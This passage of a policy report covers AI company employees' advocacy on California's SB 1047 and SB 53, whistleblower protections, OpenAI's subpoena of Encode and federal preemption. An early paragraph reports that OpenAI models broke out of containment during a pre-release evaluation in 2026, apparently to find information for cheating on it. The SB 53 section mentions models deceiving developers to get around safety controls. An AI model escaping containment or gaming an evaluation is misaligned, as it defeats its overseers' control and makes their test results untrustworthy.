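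Most of their other charges were already public, including Bing's threats to users, a security breach at OpenAI and the departure of prominent safety researchers. Kokotajlo gave Goldman a new figure on the departures, saying that only about 16 remained of the about 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most valuable work. He also described a "chilling effect" on research into its risks and said the communications and lobbying teams were gaining influence over what researchers could publish. OpenAI replied with almost the same statement it had given the New York Times in June.

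How worrying these incidents are depends on how dangerous one expects advanced AI to become. The pair conceded that none had caused a catastrophe, but said this was only because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system. Kokotajlo had told the New York Times that he saw a 70 percent chance of advanced AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. Goldman reported that other prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Meta's chief scientist Yann LeCun, thought such fears were overhyped and artificial general intelligence was decades away. Someone who agreed with them would see a small search-engine test in India as a procedural lapse.

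The Hugging Face hack in July 2026 is better evidence for the pair's view that company safeguards would not hold as models grew more capable. OpenAI's models broke out during a pre-release evaluation, apparently to look for information that would help them cheat on it. This failure of containment was far more serious than anything in the pair's letter, though it was not a catastrophe, and the following month OpenAI paused some work on its next model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls.

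### What former staff could say

Saunders and Kokotajlo had already resigned from OpenAI, so they could accuse it of fearmongering without risking their jobs. They could also cite their resignations as evidence, as Saunders (2024) did again before the Senate a month later. OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement clause in May, and Kokotajlo had refused to sign it even though refusing put his equity at risk.

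A current employee who signed the same letter by name would have publicly accused their chief executive of going back on his word. No current employee had signed even "A Right to Warn" by name, though it accused no particular company. Current staff had an anonymous hotline, which OpenAI told senators it had introduced in March 2024, according to Warren and Trahan. Employees could use it to report a danger or a breach of policy, but not to tell the governor that the company was wrong about a bill.

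The pair supported nearly every charge with a link to a news report, possibly because former staff were still bound by confidentiality. For the India incident, they linked to the New York Times article in which Kokotajlo himself was the source, so it did not independently confirm his account until Microsoft's admission was added later.

People who resign because they have lost trust in a company are also likely to judge it more harshly than those who stay. Kokotajlo thought the people who stay were the biased ones. He told Goldman that opinion inside a company follows the majority and people's incentives, so it was no surprise when an AI company's staff concluded that it ought to win the race. Both effects are plausible, and legislators could not tell from two resignations how many of OpenAI's remaining employees agreed with the letter.

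## More than 100 employees ask the governor to sign SB 1047, September 2024

SB 1047 reached Governor Newsom on 9 September 2024. The same day, more than 100 current and former employees of frontier developers published a statement supporting it. Dozens of them still worked for companies that were lobbying against the bill, whereas Saunders and Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI when they wrote in August.

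After the legislature passed the bill, Newsom was the only person left to persuade. Over the summer, Wiener had described the fight to Fortune (2024) as one between two rival camps, with AI safety experts on one side and prominent venture capitalists on the other. The employees' statement showed that people within the same company disagreed too.

### The two claims

The signatories wrote that the most powerful AI models "may soon pose severe risks", as quoted in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. Their examples were cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons, both of which the bill listed as critical harms. They also wrote that it is "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their models can cause severe harm and to put reasonable safeguards in place. They called the bill "a meaningful step forward", according to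 Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*.

Working at an AI company qualifies someone better to judge whether the company can run the tests than whether a new model would help someone build a biological weapon. Engineers know from their own work whether the company can run the tests. Employees may see a new model some months before the public does, but predicting whether it would help someone build a biological weapon also takes knowledge of weapons, which most software engineers lack.

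Meta had told Wiener that the tests had no accepted benchmarks. That is compatible with what the signatories wrote, because a company can try to get dangerous help from a model and record the result before the industry agrees on what counts as a pass. But the bill also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which is harder to judge because a more skilful user might succeed where the testers failed. The signatories' case was stronger on whether companies could run the tests than on whether they could be confident in the results.

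The signers did not accuse their employers of bad faith, as Saunders and Kokotajlo had accused OpenAI, so an employee who simply thought the company was wrong about the bill could sign without calling anyone a liar. The claims that Axios and Tech.co quote also contain no inside information.

### Who signed

Tech.co put the number of signatories at 113 and Axios at around 120. By the end of the month the bill's sponsors were citing "120+ employees at frontier AI companies", though many had already left those companies. Neither news report names an organiser or explains how anyone checked where the signatories worked. This matters most for the anonymous signatories, whom readers could not look up.

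The San Francisco Standard, as quoted by Tech.co, counted 37 signatories who then worked for companies opposing the bill. Carnegie Endowment (2024) confirms the companies' opposition, listing Google, Meta and OpenAI among the developers that had mobilised against SB 1047. Signing put the staff of two other companies much less at odds with their employers.

| Company | Its position in September 2024 | Current staff among the 37 | What signing meant for current staff |
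|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google opposed the bill | 19 | Contradicting the employer |
| OpenAI | Opposed the bill | 15 | Contradicting the employer |
| Meta | Opposed the bill | 3 | Contradicting the employer |
| Anthropic | Thought the benefits likely outweighed the costs | Not counted | Going a little further than the employer |
| xAI | Its chief executive, Elon Musk, backed the bill | Not counted | Agreeing with the chief executive |

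About a third of the 113 signatories, 37 people, were publicly at odds with their current employer. The other 76 were former employees, current staff of companies that did not oppose the bill, and anonymous signatories. Tech.co mentions the anonymous signatories separately from the 37. If any of them also worked at Google, Meta or OpenAI, the San Francisco Standard's figure is too low.

All four current OpenAI employees who signed "A Right to Warn" in June did so anonymously, so if the 37 all gave their names, OpenAI's staff had become much bolder over the summer. By September they had had three months to see whether the company meant its retreat on non-disparagement. Being one of 15 is also less frightening than being one of four, and this statement was milder than the August letter.

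Yet Axios and Tech.co named none of the 37, who appeared in the coverage only as a number. Among the other signatories, Axios named Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google; Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling highly capable AI before moving to Anthropic; and Rob Keele, the head of legal at xAI. Tech.co added Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, along with Kokotajlo and Saunders. They lent the statement prestige, but unlike the 37, none of them was contradicting a current employer.

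The bill would have had courts decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and Keele, as head of legal, would advise his company on that kind of legal risk. His signature suggests that at least one lawyer in that job thought the bill workable. But he was also agreeing with his boss, Musk, who had already endorsed the bill and called the decision "a tough call" in a post quoted by Digital Trends.

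Anthropic's own position was close to the employees'. According to Fortune, the company had told Newsom that the bill's main benefits were openness with the public about safety and pressure on companies to invest in reducing risk. It had not asked him to sign. Tech.co counted Anthropic as a supporter, which would mean Olah was repeating company policy. By a stricter definition of support, he was making a request that his chief executive had avoided.

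### The signatories' own reasons

A few of the best-known signatories had given their reasons elsewhere. A month earlier, Hinton had written to Newsom and the legislature's leaders with Yoshua Bengio, Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". It pointed out that the bill created no licensing system and did not require companies to get a government agency's permission before training a model. The professors worried about the next generation of AI if companies built it without enough care and oversight.

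Saunders told a US Senate committee on 17 September, while Newsom was still deciding, that he had resigned because he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence by itself. He wanted companies to share their test results, and an independent body to oversee them. He supported California's bill and also praised a federal framework proposed by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, whereas OpenAI's letter had presented state and federal rules as a choice between the two.

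Neither Saunders nor Hinton had a job at an AI company to lose. Tech.co speculated that the OpenAI signatories might face "the wrath" of Sam Altman, citing the old exit agreements. This was slightly out of date, since OpenAI had given up its threat to vested equity in May. Current employees had other worries, such as promotion, interesting work and the goodwill of colleagues who thought the bill would hurt the company.

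Axios reported the statement alongside OpenAI's standing objection that the bill would slow innovation. Neither Axios nor Tech.co quoted a response to the signatories from any of the five companies. Both reports came out within days of the statement, too early to show whether an employer had punished anyone. A company that wanted to avoid a fight also had good reason to keep quiet, because disciplining a signatory would have greatly strengthened the case for the bill's whistleblower section.

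### Staff who wanted a veto

Some employees of the same companies asked Newsom to veto the bill. *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, an open letter from the same month, had 228 entries, including three people from Meta, one from Google and one from OpenAI. The OpenAI employee was Lukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Meta's chief scientist, Yann LeCun, also signed, but listed himself as a professor at New York University. No entry lists Anthropic or xAI as an employer.

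They argued in their letter that the bill would stifle open-source AI (models that anyone may download and modify) and discourage investment and small businesses. They said they favoured evidence-based regulation that made AI safer in concrete ways, and that SB 1047 fell short of that. Open-source developers had the most obvious grievance, because large developers might stop releasing the free models that small companies build on, as Meta had warned in June.

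Many signatories left messages for the governor, and some are better replies to the September statement than the letter itself. Eric Auld of Together AI, a company that runs open models for customers, wrote that nobody yet knew the right safety standards and that they probably differed between applications. If he is right, testing a general-purpose model before release may be feasible but still miss the dangers that matter. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, predicted that companies would copy one another to protect themselves in court, which would stop safety practices from changing.

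Chilson had a point, because the bill did tell courts to compare a developer's protocol with those of similar companies. But courts would also have considered how good the protocol was, and an industry that copied its most careful member would be better than one in which each company chose for itself. His prediction is most convincing for new, unproven methods, because a cautious lawyer would ask why no competitor used them.

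The veto letter's signature count is unreliable because anyone could sign through a web form, and at least four people appear twice. In one message, Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of the open-source AI company Nous Research, wrote that the company had begun moving its offices out of California because of the bill. His claim is more specific than the general warnings of an exodus, though moving offices would not by itself have exempted a company from the bill.

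### How many employees agreed?

The 37 signatories from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were a tiny part of the three companies' workforce. OpenAI had roughly 1,700 employees at the time, so its 15 signatories were just under 1 percent. Google DeepMind had more than 2,000, so its 19 were also below 1 percent. Meta had three signatories among about 70,000 employees. Most Meta employees had nothing to do with training AI models, but even if only 1,000 did, three signatories would be 0.3 percent of that group.

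The signers were also self-selected. People who worry about catastrophic risk are more likely to hear about such a statement, to have friends who are signing it and to care enough to add their names. The 113 signatures therefore don't show how common this view was among AI employees. Tech.co's headline about AI workers rebelling against their employers was an overstatement even for the minority who did oppose their employers' position.

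The low share does not show that most employees opposed the bill either. If one in ten of the supporters at OpenAI both heard of the statement in time and dared to sign, the 15 signatures would imply 150 supporters, about 9 percent of the staff. If only one in 50 did, they would imply 750, or 44 percent. The estimate depends almost entirely on this rate, which nobody knows.

Comparing the two letters gives only weak evidence of how employees viewed the bill. Among staff of Google, Meta and OpenAI, 37 signed for the bill and five against it, or six counting LeCun. But employees who agreed with their company had little reason to sign anything, because its lobbyists were already arguing against the bill. The letter supporting the bill also sought signatures from employees of frontier developers, while the opposing letter sought them from the general public.

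A random sample would be better evidence, and the nearest thing to one was a poll of Californians. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which draws on anonymous supporters of the bill, describes a poll that people on both sides had worded together. The poll found 62 percent in favour and 25 percent against, with strong support among tech workers. That makes the signatories look less unusual within the wider industry. It doesn't show what people at frontier developers thought, since most tech workers in California have never trained an AI model.

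Because they were such a small share, the 37 names were weak evidence that AI companies' staff backed the bill. But a handful of people who understood the work would have been enough to show that companies could do the testing, provided they were right. The coverage gave employers and numbers, but not how many of the 37 had ever tested a model for dangerous capabilities.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, a day before his deadline. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) nonetheless accepted much of what the signatories believed. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that companies must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors must face clear and enforceable consequences. He also disagreed with OpenAI's main argument against the bill, rejecting the view that California had no role in the national security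 side of AI and saying that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act.

His first objection was that the bill selected models by the cost and amount of computing used to train them. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". This challenged the signatories' focus on "the most powerful" models, and it has some merit, because a small model trained on biological data could still help someone make a weapon.

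The state's power to update the computing threshold only partly answered this concern, because the $100 million cost threshold was fixed and a cheap model would have stayed outside the law however dangerous it was. A governor mainly worried about this could have asked for a lower threshold or a test based on capabilities. Astral Codex Ten objected that nobody had campaigned against the bill for being too soft on small models, and that opponents had wanted assurances that it would leave small developers alone. That makes its softness on small models an odd reason for leaving large models unregulated too.

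Newsom's second objection was that the bill took no account of how people used a model. It applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford professor who signed the veto letter, had asked the governor to regulate use cases instead, and the industry had long argued for rules on harmful use rather than on development.

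Rules about use suit hiring software or medical advice, where a known business uses the system for a known purpose, but they suit the signatories' examples badly. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that if terrorists adapt a freely available model to make a weapon, a rule about use would work only if the terrorists obeyed it. The developer is the last law-abiding party who can do anything to prevent this. Newsom did not explain how a rule about use would deal with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

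Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on evidence, and complained that the bill was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The same criticism could be made of the signatories, who had predicted severe risks "soon" and, in the passages that Axios quotes, offered no data. But the bill's tests, audits and incident reports would have produced some of the evidence he wanted. He pointed instead to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing and to risk studies by his own agencies, neither of which gave the state a right to see a company's test results.

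Wiener answered the same day in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a release by the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. He called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and mocked Newsom for complaining that it went both too far and not far enough. The mockery was unfair, since a law can cover harmless uses of large models and also miss dangerous small ones. Wiener made a stronger point when he said he would have welcomed the criticism while the legislature could still amend the bill. Legislators could have changed the threshold with an ordinary amendment in June, but by late September an objection to it could only be a reason for a veto.

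Supporters suspected that Newsom's stated reasons for the veto were not the real ones. Astral Codex Ten singled out Ron Conway, a billionaire investor who gave $200,000 to help Newsom defeat a recall election in 2021 and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. Conway plainly had better access to the governor than a DeepMind engineer did. But this account comes from the losing side, and although it shows that Newsom owed Conway a favour, it doesn't show that he vetoed the bill for that reason.

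Newsom disagreed with the bill about which models to regulate and whether to regulate models or their uses. The signatories' two claims, written in general terms that more than 100 people could agree on, did not settle either question. Newsom did not deny that severe risks might come soon or that companies could test for them, and he did not mention the employees or the whistleblower section.

The sponsors' release also listed support from more than 70 academic researchers, several large unions, over 180 artists and more than 4,000 people who had telephoned the governor's office. It offered interviews with three former OpenAI employees (Saunders, Cullen O'Keefe and Jeffrey Wu) but with no current employee of any AI company.

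The legislature did not override the veto. It would have needed 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill had passed with fewer than 50. Newsom meanwhile recruited AI advisers, including the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li. The Markup had reported that Li came out against SB 1047 in August. Newsom then convened a working group to develop a policy framework for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the staff analysis of Wiener's bill the following year.

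## SB 53 and federal preemption, 2025

Wiener's SB 53 began in spring 2025 with protections for whistleblowers and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025). Newsom's working group published its recommendations in June, about nine months after he vetoed SB 1047, and Wiener then added rules on disclosing safety practices and reporting incidents. The Senate had passed the early version 37 to 0 in May, and the Assembly passed the final one 45 to 7 in September, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September.

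### What SB 53 requires

As enacted, SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). SB 1047 had the same threshold but also a $100 million cost test, which SB 53 drops. Most duties apply to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

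A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it judges whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, protects unreleased models from theft and uses outside testers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

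Large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents to that office. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

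| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk was unreasonable | No rule except the developer's own framework |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
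| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computing, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents |

Wiener made several of the cuts late. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* notes that an earlier version would have required audits from 2030 and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. The final maximum penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large.

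The law sets no minimum standard of safety. Each developer chooses the thresholds and precautions in its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer does not follow them. A company with a vague framework therefore has fewer commitments to break than one with a demanding framework. Publishing the frameworks may counteract this, because outsiders can compare them and embarrass the company with the weakest one, but a company that does not mind embarrassment can comply with little effort.

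### Who may report what, and to whom

The whistleblower clauses protect employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That clearly covers a researcher who tests models for dangerous capabilities, but probably not a programmer on another team who sees the results. Contractors are not covered.

SB 53's whistleblower clauses protect an employee's report if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The second ground applies even if the developer has broken no law. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. Journalists and state legislators are not on the list, so the clauses do not cover signing an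 open letter.

Wiener told the September hearing that these protections also apply to smaller models, according to CalMatters. They do so only at companies that count as frontier developers because of a larger model.

An employee whom the company punishes for making a report can sue. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a high standard, that it would have punished the employee anyway. A court can block the punishment while the case continues and order the company to pay a successful employee's legal fees.

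Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, points out that SB 53's whistleblower clauses do not specify damages or back pay, which are typical in whistleblower law. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig tells employers, in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, that employees may pursue damages. The firm may be right, because SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws in place, but an employee deciding whether to speak up could not be sure a court would agree.

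Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it and share the reports with directors every quarter. This resembles part of what the "Right to Warn" signatories requested in 2024, although they also wanted the channel to reach an independent organisation.

SB 53 lets covered employees report foreseeable dangers, so the San Francisco Public Press misreads the law when it lists it as giving no protection before harm occurs, in *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Actual injury is part of the definition of some critical safety incidents, and that definition helps determine which employees the whistleblower clauses cover. The newspaper is right that the clauses exclude most staff. An excluded employee can still report a violation of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law,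 but doesn't have SB 53's protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

Wiener's office replaced dozens of lines in these clauses between 2 and 5 September. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a policy nonprofit that co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about trade secrets and bad publicity. He defended the result as balancing those concerns with protecting the public. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his spokesperson would not say who had taken part.

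The companies' worry about secrets is hard to reconcile with the law, which lets only officials and people inside the company receive reports and exempts employees' reports from public records requests. Excluding contractors and most employees reduces the number of possible leaks, but some of them may be the first to notice a problem.

### Where the companies stood

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the final amendments. It preferred federal rules but said that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". In its letter to the legislature, it contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also argued that without a law, companies could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete.

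Anthropic's position had changed less than it seems, because SB 53 did most of what the company had asked for in July 2024. Its main concession was on protection for employees who report dangers that aren't illegal. Amodei even told KQED that the bill could go further (*SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*).

OpenAI never registered a position for or against the bill. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom on 11 August without naming SB 53. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it signed a parallel set of rules, such as the EU's Code of Practice for AI, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the EU code and had already committed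 to testing with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so it could have qualified by either route.

Lehane argued, as Jason Kwon had in 2024, that the states lacked the necessary national security expertise. He also wanted to spare companies from duplicated and inconsistent rules. These are good reasons for California not to build its own testing laboratory, but SB 53 did not propose one. It required companies to publish their safety plans, and neither the EU's rules nor a federal testing agreement was a good substitute for that. Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* notes that companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency under the EU's rules. A company can have a federal testing agreement without publishing anything.

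The final law grants a small part of the request. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as California's. The law has no such exemption for frameworks or transparency reports.

After the bill passed, Lehane said that OpenAI had "worked to improve" it, and Kwon said the company "did not oppose" it. OpenAI had not formally opposed the bill, but it had asked for an exemption from most of the law, which would have served it about as well as defeating the bill. The company did come to prefer SB 53 to the alternatives. The San Francisco Public Press reports that OpenAI later lobbied New York's governor to bring the tougher RAISE Act into line with California's law.

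Google and Meta were quieter than they had been in 2024. Wiener wrote to both companies and to OpenAI in July to ask for their views, and most of the industry stayed publicly neutral, according to a newsletter by Project Liberty (2025). Three trade groups, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They argued that existing law already protected whistleblowers and that "danger" was too subjective a test in a field where researchers disagree about risk. They also said a revenue threshold would miss small developers of dangerous models, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. The governor's working group had given a similar warning about thresholds based on a developer's size.

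### No sign of a staff letter

Nobody appears to have organised a staff letter supporting SB 53 like the one that more than 100 employees signed for SB 1047. The legislature's lists of supporters include unions, charities and Anthropic, but no group of AI company staff. While the bill awaited Newsom's decision, Senator Scott Wiener published endorsements from professors, startup founders and advocacy groups. Encode (2025) published a letter to Newsom from a coalition of organisations, dated 24 September. Some employees may have lobbied privately.

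SB 53 most likely drew no similar employee letter because its supporters had less need of one than SB 1047's did. It implemented recommendations from Newsom's experts, it had passed the Senate with no votes against, and no frontier developer was openly asking for a veto. In 2024, employees could surprise the governor by telling him that people inside OpenAI and Google disagreed with their companies' lobbyists. A year later, the lobbyists were mostly speaking through trade groups, and Anthropic's staff could leave support for the bill to their employer.

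The weakened text may also have discouraged people from signing. Anyone who had wanted audits and a ban on unreasonably dangerous models had less reason to support it, and its whistleblower clauses no longer covered most of the people who might have signed.

Lack of time explains little, because the 2024 statement appeared the same day SB 1047 reached Newsom. Fear is harder to rule out. OpenAI had by then demanded Encode's communications about SB 53, but Encode didn't make this public until October, so few employees can have known about it while the bill was pending.

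### The subpoena to Encode

In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy went to Nathan Calvin's home to serve him with an OpenAI subpoena for documents. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, an organisation with three full-time employees, which OpenAI also subpoenaed. OpenAI sought the documents as part of its litigation with Elon Musk. Encode was not a party to the case, but it had filed an amicus brief supporting some of Musk's arguments against OpenAI's restructuring.

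Calvin described the subpoena on X on 10 October, after Newsom signed SB 53. He said OpenAI had used the Musk case as a pretext "to intimidate their critics" while legislators were still debating the bill. He said he had waited because he did not want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill (Goldman 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*).

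Kwon replied by publishing the nine requests, which Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of OpenAI, reproduces in *OpenAI #15*. Most concerned whether Musk had helped found Encode, funded it or coordinated with it, and what Encode knew about bids to buy OpenAI. Some also covered Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. But three went well beyond Musk. OpenAI wanted the names of all Encode's funders, all its documents about OpenAI's governance, and "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI".

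Kwon argued that Encode had been among the first outside groups to side with Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding, so OpenAI had reason to ask whether a competitor was backing it. He called subpoenas a routine step in litigation and said lawyers usually ask for "all" documents, then negotiate over what the other side will hand over. He also said that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers, and that the deputy in this case had called ahead to arrange a time.

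Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, disputed much of this. He said it was highly unusual to subpoena a nonprofit for filing an amicus brief, and that Encode's brief had included information about its funding. He knew of three other groups that OpenAI had subpoenaed, and none had filed a brief in the Musk case. All three had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. One was the Midas Project, whose founder, Tyler Johnston, said that OpenAI would have got a simple answer if it had asked a simple question about Musk.

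Kwon's explanation accounts for the requests about Musk but not the one about SB 53. A lawyer interested only in Musk's role in the bill could have asked for documents that mentioned him. Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had long been asking who funded Encode's efforts on both the lawsuit and SB 53, so its inclusion of the bill was not just a drafting error.

The wording of OpenAI's demand for documents does not establish whether the company meant to intimidate anyone. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Encode refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. That would be consistent with Lee's suggestion, but also with a demand meant mainly to worry the recipient.

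The request could also have exposed insiders. Calvin said it covered his messages with former OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had signed "A Right to Warn", publicly made the same point. Any OpenAI employee who had quietly advised Encode on the whistleblower clauses would have had reason to worry about who might read their messages.

### Joshua Achiam's objection

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, was the most senior employee to criticise the company over the subpoena. His team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated aim that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. He replied to Calvin the same day, writing "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career" that "this doesn't seem great".

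He was protesting against his employer's conduct, not endorsing SB 53. He wrote that his opinions about the bill were "entirely orthogonal" to what he was saying and that this was not the time to give them. He did say that whistleblower protections were important and that OpenAI could and should work on AI safety bills like SB 53, but a person could believe both and still want Newsom to veto this one. He was not a whistleblower, since he revealed nothing that Calvin and Kwon had not already made public.

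Achiam compared the episode with the row over OpenAI's exit agreements. He called Daniel Kokotajlo "genuinely heroic" for his stand in 2024 and said OpenAI had then recognised and corrected its mistake. He concluded that the company could lose the public's trust if it even seemed to target "the little guy". He wrote that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one" and that abuses of power can grow out of small decisions that nobody challenges. He also said that Musk was out to get the company, and that he would not work there if it were not sincerely committed to doing good.

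Kwon had written that OpenAI staff were free to express their views on regulation even when they disagreed with the company. He linked to a post as evidence that OpenAI had told employees in 2024 that they could sign a petition for SB 1047. If it had, the 15 OpenAI employees who backed that bill had some assurance before they signed. Achiam evidently did not feel protected by this assurance, perhaps because he was criticising the company's legal tactics rather than a bill. Mowshowitz was hostile to OpenAI's behaviour but thought companies could reasonably expect employees not to air internal problems in public without permission.

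Achiam stayed at OpenAI for another nine months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that in February 2026 the company disbanded the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere, and Achiam became "chief futurist". OpenAI called the change routine, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist*. In July he announced that he was leaving after nearly nine years. AINauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), which summarises a Wired report, says he told staff that no single incident had prompted his departure and that he would keep working on safe AI outside the major laboratories.

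None of this shows that OpenAI punished him, and an outsider could not tell whether he was quietly demoted or lost his team in an ordinary reorganisation. He lost the team four months after the post, but OpenAI had closed safety teams before. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that several other people in safety roles left in the summer of 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems.

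### The December letter against preemption

Congress could preempt any of the protections in SB 53, and the law itself provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. SB 53 also overrides local rules on the same subject, so California cities have lost the freedom to regulate that the state wants to keep for itself.

In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The idea returned later in the year, and on 2 December the National Whistleblower Center, nine other organisations and seven individuals wrote to the leaders of Congress to oppose it. Three of the seven had worked at OpenAI: Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and Todor Markov. Markov was working at Anthropic in April, but the letter gives no affiliations, so it doesn't show whether he was still there. Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell, who had supported "A Right to Warn", also signed.

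The signatories argued in Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) that preemption would harm whistleblowers even if Congress left whistleblower laws untouched. Many of those laws protect people who report violations, so if Congress cancelled a state's AI rules, employees would keep "the right to report violations of laws that no longer exist". Preemption would also remove SB 53's protection for people who report catastrophic risks when no law has been broken.

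The argument about violations is the stronger one because it applies to every state AI law and to any employee who might report a breach. The letter makes SB 53 sound broader than it is. When employees report a danger that breaks no law, SB 53 protects only those with certain jobs. The signatories' most painful example was the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, whose family is suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. They wrote that no employee would have had legal protection for reporting the warning signs outside the company. SB 53's catastrophic-risk clause would not have helped, because it covers only risks to more than 50 people or of $1 billion in damage.

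The signatories also rejected a possible compromise in which Congress would preempt state laws but pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Charles Grassley had introduced in May. Judged only on whistleblower protection, the compromise would have been a good one. Luskin describes the federal bill as covering all employees and contractors in the sector, with no threshold of deaths or damage. The signatories wanted the bill, but not in exchange for preemption, because a whistleblower's report does little good if no authority has a rule to enforce.

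OpenAI, their former employer, wanted Congress to do nearly the opposite. In his statement on SB 53, Lehane said that OpenAI supported "a single federal approach", possibly built around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, instead of "a patchwork of state laws". Anthropic also preferred federal rules but had not waited for them. OpenAI may still have wanted some regulation. The signatories claimed that the companies demanding preemption had "consistently opposed federal legislation", which is too sweeping, since OpenAI had endorsed three modest federal AI bills in 2024.

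On 11 December, without waiting for Congress, President Trump signed an executive order directing the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI rules and threatening to withhold broadband funding from states that kept them, the San Francisco Public Press reported. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

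## OpenAI staff give money to sponsors of AI safety laws, 2026

In 2026 Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, the lawmakers behind New York's and California's AI safety laws, ran for Congress. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a group that spent millions of dollars to defeat Bores. Some OpenAI employees donated to Bores, to Wiener and to a rival group called Guardrails Alliance.

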